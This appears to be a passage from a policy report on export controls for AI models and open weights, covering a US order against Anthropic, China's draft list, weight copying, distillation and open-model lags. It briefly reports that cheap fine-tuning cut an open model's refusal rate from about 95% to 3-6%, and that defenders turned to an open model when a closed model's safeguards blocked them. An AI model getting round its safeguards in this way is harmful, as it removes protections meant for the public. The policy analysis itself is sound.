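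Opponents of the June order treat the bill as evidence that Commerce lacked the power it used, since Congress would not need to grant a power Commerce already had. The Office of Senator McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) gives them some support, because it acknowledges that the 2018 act does not explicitly address remote access. But this evidence is not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law confirming a power that an agency already claims, to settle doubts about it.

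The bill would end the argument about whether a prompt is an export, because it would let the bureau control remote access to items that the export rules already cover. Its sponsors were thinking largely of cloud infrastructure. Officials would still have to decide that a model is one of those items and explain which models are dangerous enough to need a licence.

### China's draft list

China has proposed clearer answers to some of the same questions. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but not access to one through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases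 or papers. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

Under a rule like this, Anthropic would have needed permission to install Fable 5 on servers in another country, but not to let it answer a question from Canada. Like the 2025 American rule, and unlike the 2026 order, such a rule applies to possession of the model. It also suits Chinese companies, which can keep selling access to foreign customers without checking their nationality.

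The draft is stricter than American law in one respect. American rules exclude published material, but the draft offers simplified licensing for open-source exports, which implies that a developer might need official permission before first publishing a restricted model. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. How much licensing slows new open-weight releases will depend on what the final list covers and how quickly officials grant licences. The controls would work only before publication, since the draft does not control technology that is already public.

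### What an order can switch off

The June order took effect within hours, whether or not a court would have upheld it. Anthropic thought the government was wrong but obeyed because it faced penalties. It was able to comply because customers could reach the models only through servers that it or its cloud partners ran. American officials had no such control over PGP, which had spread abroad before they could act. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, the weights would probably have been outside the EAR by the time the government sent its letter three days later, and copies would have been on computers that no American official could reach.

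Acting this quickly helps when the government is right, but it makes mistakes more harmful. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost the models without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. Some organisations used Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in their own systems, so the order took a tool from defenders as well as from possible attackers. The warning and hearing in the FRONTIER Act would delay action by days or weeks to check whether the danger is real.

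It is also unclear how much danger the order averted. The four House members asked Lutnick whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability and remained in public use. If so, the order took the ability from Anthropic's customers, most of them harmless, and left it with anyone who had downloaded a comparable model. Hoefer says officials can control a model only when it adds to what an adversary could already do, or they can control any model with a dangerous ability, even if others have it too. The second approach would cover nearly every frontier model, and Hoefer expects officials to drift towards it because it requires less knowledge of what rival models can do. He also sees a serious argument for it, since nobody can take an ability back once it has spread, and a government that waits for proof may act too late.

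Reddie sees the June order as a sign of a wider change from controlling files to controlling who may use an ability and for what. Such controls work only if the companies that host the models watch their users and judge their intentions. Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries that depend on American models to negotiate guarantees of access and to keep open-weight models in reserve, because Washington cannot switch those off.

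## Whether published weights can be contained

Anyone can copy the weights of even the largest open-weight models, which is usually what people mean when they call control of weights futile. But running a copy takes hardware, and the amount varies enormously between models.

### Copying a model and running it

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. People who run large models often compress them by storing each weight in four bits, with some loss of accuracy. Compressed this way, K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A one-gigabit-per-second internet connection could copy the file in a little over three hours.

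A chip works quickly only on weights in its own fast memory. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of it, so K3 would need at least 18 H100s, plus some memory for the conversation. A server with eight newer 192-gigabyte chips would barely hold the model and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Renting 18 H100s at $2 an hour each would cost only $36 an hour.

An ordinary computer could in principle run K3 by reading its weights from disk. The model uses about 104 billion weights for each token, or 52 gigabytes at four bits per weight. A fast disk reads about 7 gigabytes a second, so each token could take more than seven seconds, and a 500-token answer about an hour. An agent that had to write a million tokens for a long attack would need about three months.

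| Model | Size at four bits per weight | Copying time at one gigabit a second | Hardware to run it at a useful speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 4 gigabytes | About half a minute | An ordinary laptop |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 gigabytes | About five minutes | A powerful desktop computer |
| Kimi K3 | 1.4 terabytes | About three hours | At least 18 H100 chips, or fewer newer ones |

Running smaller models takes no specialist skill either. Gomes names Ollama and LM Studio as programs that run compressed models on consumer hardware, and Alibaba released its Qwen3.5 family with official instructions for running it locally. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on their phone, with no signal.

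Running K3 takes a data centre, which can be traced through its owner, address or electricity bills, while running an 8-billion-weight model takes nothing that would attract attention. But the hardware barrier weakens as the cost of running a model of a given ability falls.

### Why nobody can recall a released model

In February 2023, Meta offered its language model LLaMA only to researchers who applied for it. About a week later, someone posted the weights as a torrent, which lets downloaders share pieces of a file with one another, so there was no central server to shut down. Meta sent takedown requests, but the copies kept circulating. Within days, a volunteer had written a program that ran the smallest version on a laptop. The leak did little visible harm, probably because the models of 2023 could do so little, but it showed that one careless or disloyal recipient can undo a restricted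 release.

Developers now publish weights deliberately, and users make modified copies. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen by March 2026. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that the Qwen family has passed one billion downloads. Even if Alibaba withdrew its own files, these copies would remain.

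Modified copies are also harder to find. A website can recognise an exact copy by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, but changing a single weight changes the hash. The site could instead compare the weights themselves, since most modified models stay close to the original, but it can do this only for files it holds, not for copies on its users' computers.

Anyone who has a model's weights can also remove its safeguards. According to a House report described in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), spending an estimated $4,400 cut the refusal rate of the Chinese company Zhipu's newest open model from roughly 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent.

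### Where control could still act

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint needs someone whom a government can identify and who can refuse. Five places might qualify as chokepoints.

While one company holds the only copy of a model's weights, its government can order it to delay publication, test the model or keep the weights private. American export rules mostly stop applying once weights are public, so a US order would have to come before publication, and it could bind only developers under US jurisdiction. Only Beijing has that power over Kimi K3. Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* describes reported talks in July between Chinese officials and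 Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting the transfer of model weights abroad. Yet at a conference around the same time, Xi Jinping reaffirmed China's commitment to open-source AI.

The draft that followed in October added AI to a catalogue that Beijing had recently used for rare earths, magnets and battery materials. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counts 40 additions, of which 14 are bans and 26 require licences. ChinaTalk suggests that officials are using the interim registrations to collect data before deciding what to license, and that exporting a model is harder to define than exporting a metal ingot.

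**Hosting platforms.** Hugging Face is an American company, so Congress could make it remove particular models. According to Lawfare, the debate in Washington in the summer of 2026 included making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Removal would stop casual users and companies that avoid legal risk, but an attacker could still find the file on a Chinese site or through a torrent. Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check who their users were, ending open access while doing little to reduce foreign risks.

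Removing a model can also hurt defenders. During July's intrusion, Hugging Face's security team first tried a leading American model, but its safeguards blocked the work. The team then used GLM-5.2, an open model from Zhipu (Z.ai). ECNS's *U.S.' restriction on Chinese open-source models access could risk falling behind rivals* (2026) quotes an interview in which Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said, "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission." ECNS is a Chinese state news agency and Delangue's business depends on open models, but the problem he describes is real. It also supports giving verified defenders fuller access to closed models.

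Amazon, Microsoft and smaller firms such as Together AI sell access to open models that run on their machines. A government could forbid them to offer a particular model, which would cut off most customers who lack the hardware to run it themselves. Stopping someone who rents chips and loads a private copy would be harder, because cloud companies do not normally inspect what their customers run. The customer checks that Egan and Heim proposed might catch some of these renters. *You Can't Export Control the Future*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that such points of access, including interfaces, identity systems and monitoring tools, deserve more attention than denying chips.

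American rules would still leave many clouds uncovered. Gomes cites a count of 101 cloud regions, or groups of data centres, that offer the graphics chips used for AI. China and the United States host 49 of them, and other countries host 52. Gomes expects strict rules to push users towards foreign providers with less oversight.

Controls on chips do not contain weights that are already public, but they can slow the training of the next model. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) finds evidence that the controls limit the computing power of Chinese companies, even if they did not stop DeepSeek. The House Select Committee on China argues that the United States has an advantage it has not fully used, because China still cannot make frontier chips in the numbers and quality it wants and depends partly on foreign cloud services.

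Smuggling is one gap in the controls. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025 before the US Justice Department broke it up. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that renting chips abroad was another gap, and that the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule in November 2026 to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely.

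**The security of unreleased weights.** A thief who posts a closed model's weights publishes them as completely as the developer could. A large file helps the defender because a company can cap the traffic leaving the computers that hold its weights. At 10 megabits a second, a 1.4-terabyte file would take 13 days to copy, which would give the developer time to notice the theft. An employee with a portable drive could avoid the cap, so the company would also have to control who can enter the building and connect to the machines.

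### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Developers can try to make a model less dangerous before publishing its weights. Moonshot did this for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026, by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The model's predecessor had scored 33 percent.

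Removing the material roughly doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, which matters if the tasks it failed are the most dangerous ones. Even so, the model released to the public was much better at hacking than the previous one. Much of hacking is ordinary programming, such as reading code and noticing mistakes, and a developer cannot remove that from the training data without ruining the model as a coding assistant. The method should work better where the dangerous knowledge is narrower, such as how to make a particular pathogen, although someone with the missing material could try to teach it to the model afterwards.

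Developers can also offer a model as a hosted service before they publish its weights. Moonshot did this with K3, which gave British and American officials time to test it. Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 12 days after launch. Twelve days is enough time to test a model and issue a warning, but rarely enough for thousands of organisations to fix the problems found.

### Chinese models in American companies

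Because Chinese developers publish most of the strongest open models, the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, examined American companies' use of these models in a report published on 20 November 2026. They warned that removing the models later would take years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

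Their three case studies show how deeply companies have built the models into their products:

- Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on American servers. One assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls.
- Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a Moonshot model. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified it.
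- DoorDash has approved 25 families of Chinese models and put them to significant use, which it defines as spending at least $5,000 on running them.

According to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, the chairs did not allege that any of the companies had broken the law, or establish that the models had led to a cyberattack or a leak of sensitive data. They drew a comparison with Huawei and ZTE, whose cheap telephone equipment Congress later paid $5 billion to remove from American networks.

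The comparison with telephone networks fits badly in two ways. First, replacing a model is much easier than rebuilding a network. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one model could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost at once. Second, Airbnb's copy of Qwen runs on servers that Alibaba does not control. The model's output is still a risk. Some researchers have found that certain Chinese models produce less secure code when a request mentions politically sensitive topics.

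Uren (2026) says in Lawfare that the chairs are vague about the danger. They warn that ordinary security checks might miss hidden problems, but Uren replies that this is true of any AI system. DoorDash already treats its models' outputs and proposed actions as untrusted.

Nobody knows how much American companies use Chinese models. The chairs found that Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads from the leading site for open models over the previous year. But downloads don't measure use, because a company may download a model a hundred times and never use it, or download it once and serve millions of customers.

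Figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, come closer to measuring use. In August 2026, 60 percent of its American requests by volume went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The share for the whole economy may be higher, because OpenRouter has no records of companies that run models on their own machines, or lower, because it also has none of the many customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

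Much of the demand for Chinese models comes from their lower cost. Uren reports that American models can cost companies up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones when they buy access over the internet. American open models are a weak alternative. The best of them ranked tenth, behind six Chinese models, in an independent comparison that the chairs reviewed.

Garbarino and Moolenaar would bar Chinese models from federal systems, from work on federal contracts and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. An October order had already removed DeepSeek from federal civilian systems. They also want an AI bill of materials, a list of the models inside a product, which might have revealed Composer 2's origins sooner. Congress has enacted none of the recommendations. Some companies are reacting anyway. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because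 of "geopolitical risk". Rules like these could reduce dependence on Chinese suppliers, but would not keep the models from criminals, who don't depend on federal contracts.

### How far open models trail

The lag between closed and open models is how long an ability is available only from developers who can withdraw it. Estimates of this lag vary, partly because they compare different things.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
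|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2026 | Chinese models with the American frontier, on average since 2023 | 7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with the frontier | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6 | About 6 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Open with closed models, on hacking tests | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open with closed models, on general ability | About 4 months |
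| Mozilla, September 2026 | The length of task that open and closed models can complete | 4.4 months |

Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, cited the first figure in testimony to Congress, and National Law Review reports the two from CAISI. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, based its own estimate on data from METR, an organisation that measures models by how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model finishes half the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, that is about 12 hours.

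Mozilla calculates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a lag of 4.4 months means they can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can. The length has been doubling faster for open models, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about eleven months. This is probably a poor forecast, because catching up is easier than overtaking, but the lag does not appear to be growing.

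An average lag can also mislead policymakers about a particular danger. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) argues that they should consider what Chinese systems can do as well as how far behind they are. An open model six months behind may already be able to attack a poorly defended company, and the existence of a newer closed model does not make it less dangerous.

### Distillation

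In a typical distillation campaign, a developer opens many accounts, asks a hosted model large numbers of questions, and trains its own model on the replies. Federal investigators found that Chinese developers hid behind fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which disguise where a request comes from. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency assessed that six leading Chinese developers had run such campaigns on an industrial scale, probably with the Chinese government's awareness.

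The student model may also lack the teacher's safeguards, a concern Garbarino and Moolenaar raised when they opened their inquiry, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns*. If the developer publishes the student's weights, some of a closed model's abilities will be in a file that nobody can take back.

It is hard to tell how much Chinese progress depends on distillation. A developer still needs chips and engineers to train a model the size of K3 and can buy training examples legally. The House report cites a Forbes estimate that American data-labelling firms earn about $500 million a year selling data to Chinese laboratories. Blocking distillation would lengthen the lag considerably if it accounts for most of the progress, but if it accounts for little, closing fraudulent accounts would mainly protect the American companies' revenue.

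Hosted providers can act against distillation by verifying customers and limiting bulk requests. They could do more by sharing information about suspicious accounts, but American laboratories fear that this could break competition law and have asked Congress for an exemption. After K3's release, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also raised the possibility of sanctions over distillation.

### The industry letter and American open weights

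K3 also led officials to consider restricting open models more generally, and the industry letter of July 2026 was a reply. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*, the letter had 35 original signatories and grew to 77, including OpenAI and Google. Anthropic and Amazon were not among them. Anthropic nevertheless publicly opposed blanket bans, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported. The letter had more than 270 signatories by the time the Russian newspaper Kommersant wrote about it.

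Kommersant's *Победа открытых весов* ("The victory of open weights") credits the letter for the White House's decision to leave open models out of its August testing framework. The letter may have helped, but the practical limits of voluntary testing also explain the decision.

Some in Congress want to compete with Chinese open models. *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) reports that the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which was moving through Congress in September, would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Garbarino and Moolenaar propose that the government give American developers of open models computing power, shared testing facilities and federal customers. They would also let these developers lawfully distil American frontier models by training on their outputs with permission. Uren, who supports the plan,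 expects lobbyists for OpenAI and Anthropic to hate that part.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* suggests giving laboratories the competition-law exemption they want, so that they could cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, they would publish capable open versions of their models on a regular schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute accepts that these models would have to fall within a narrow range to beat their Chinese rivals, be safe to publish and not harm the laboratories' business.

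These proposals would reduce American dependence on China, which is a different goal from keeping dangerous abilities away from attackers. Each American release would also be permanent. A release would add little danger if Chinese models of equal ability were already public, but a more capable American model would help attackers everywhere.

### What a delay is worth

Supporters of control can concede that most abilities will eventually reach the public and still want to delay them, though the value of a delay depends on how people use the time. Just Security makes a limited version of the argument for delay when it writes that export controls "may buy time" but can no longer decide which country leads in AI.

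Suppose a closed model finds a flaw in software that 1,000 hospitals use, and the maker issues a fix. Each month, a fifth of the still-exposed hospitals install it. About 410 remain exposed after four months and about 170 after eight. If an open model able to exploit the flaw arrives after eight months instead of four, 240 more hospitals will have the fix by then. But if hospitals install the fix only after hearing of an attack, the extra four months don't protect any of them.

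Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that the immediate problem is that AI finds flaws faster than organisations can repair them. In that case, a longer delay would help only if organisations used it to reduce their backlog of repairs. The delay also prevents defenders without access to the closed model from using its ability to find flaws, and the number of defenders affected depends on how widely the developer shares the model.

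The June order against Anthropic shows how hard it is to measure the time gained. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days of the order, and a Lawfare article argued that denying access does not keep the United States ahead. GLM-5.2 was comparable to an American model about six months older, so its release does not show that the withdrawn models' abilities were already public. But it suggests that an order lasting a few weeks could protect little unless defenders used those weeks to prepare.

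Four kinds of evidence would show whether a control gave defenders useful time. Testers could run the same hacking or biology tests on each new open and closed model, as AISI has begun to do, and see whether open models fall further behind after a control takes effect. Software makers and hospitals could report how many systems they had repaired before an open model gained the relevant ability. Investigators could record which model an attacker used, to show whether attacks rise after a release. Researchers could survey defenders who had to do without a restricted model, to find out how the delay hurt their work.

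The November rule on remote chip access offers a test of chip controls. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). A longer gap would support the case for chip controls, but Moonshot's estimate is not neutral evidence, and China's new export rules could also delay its releases. Researchers would therefore need to compare Moonshot with Chinese developers that have enough chips at home, since Beijing's rules would affect them all but the American rule would mainly affect Moonshot.
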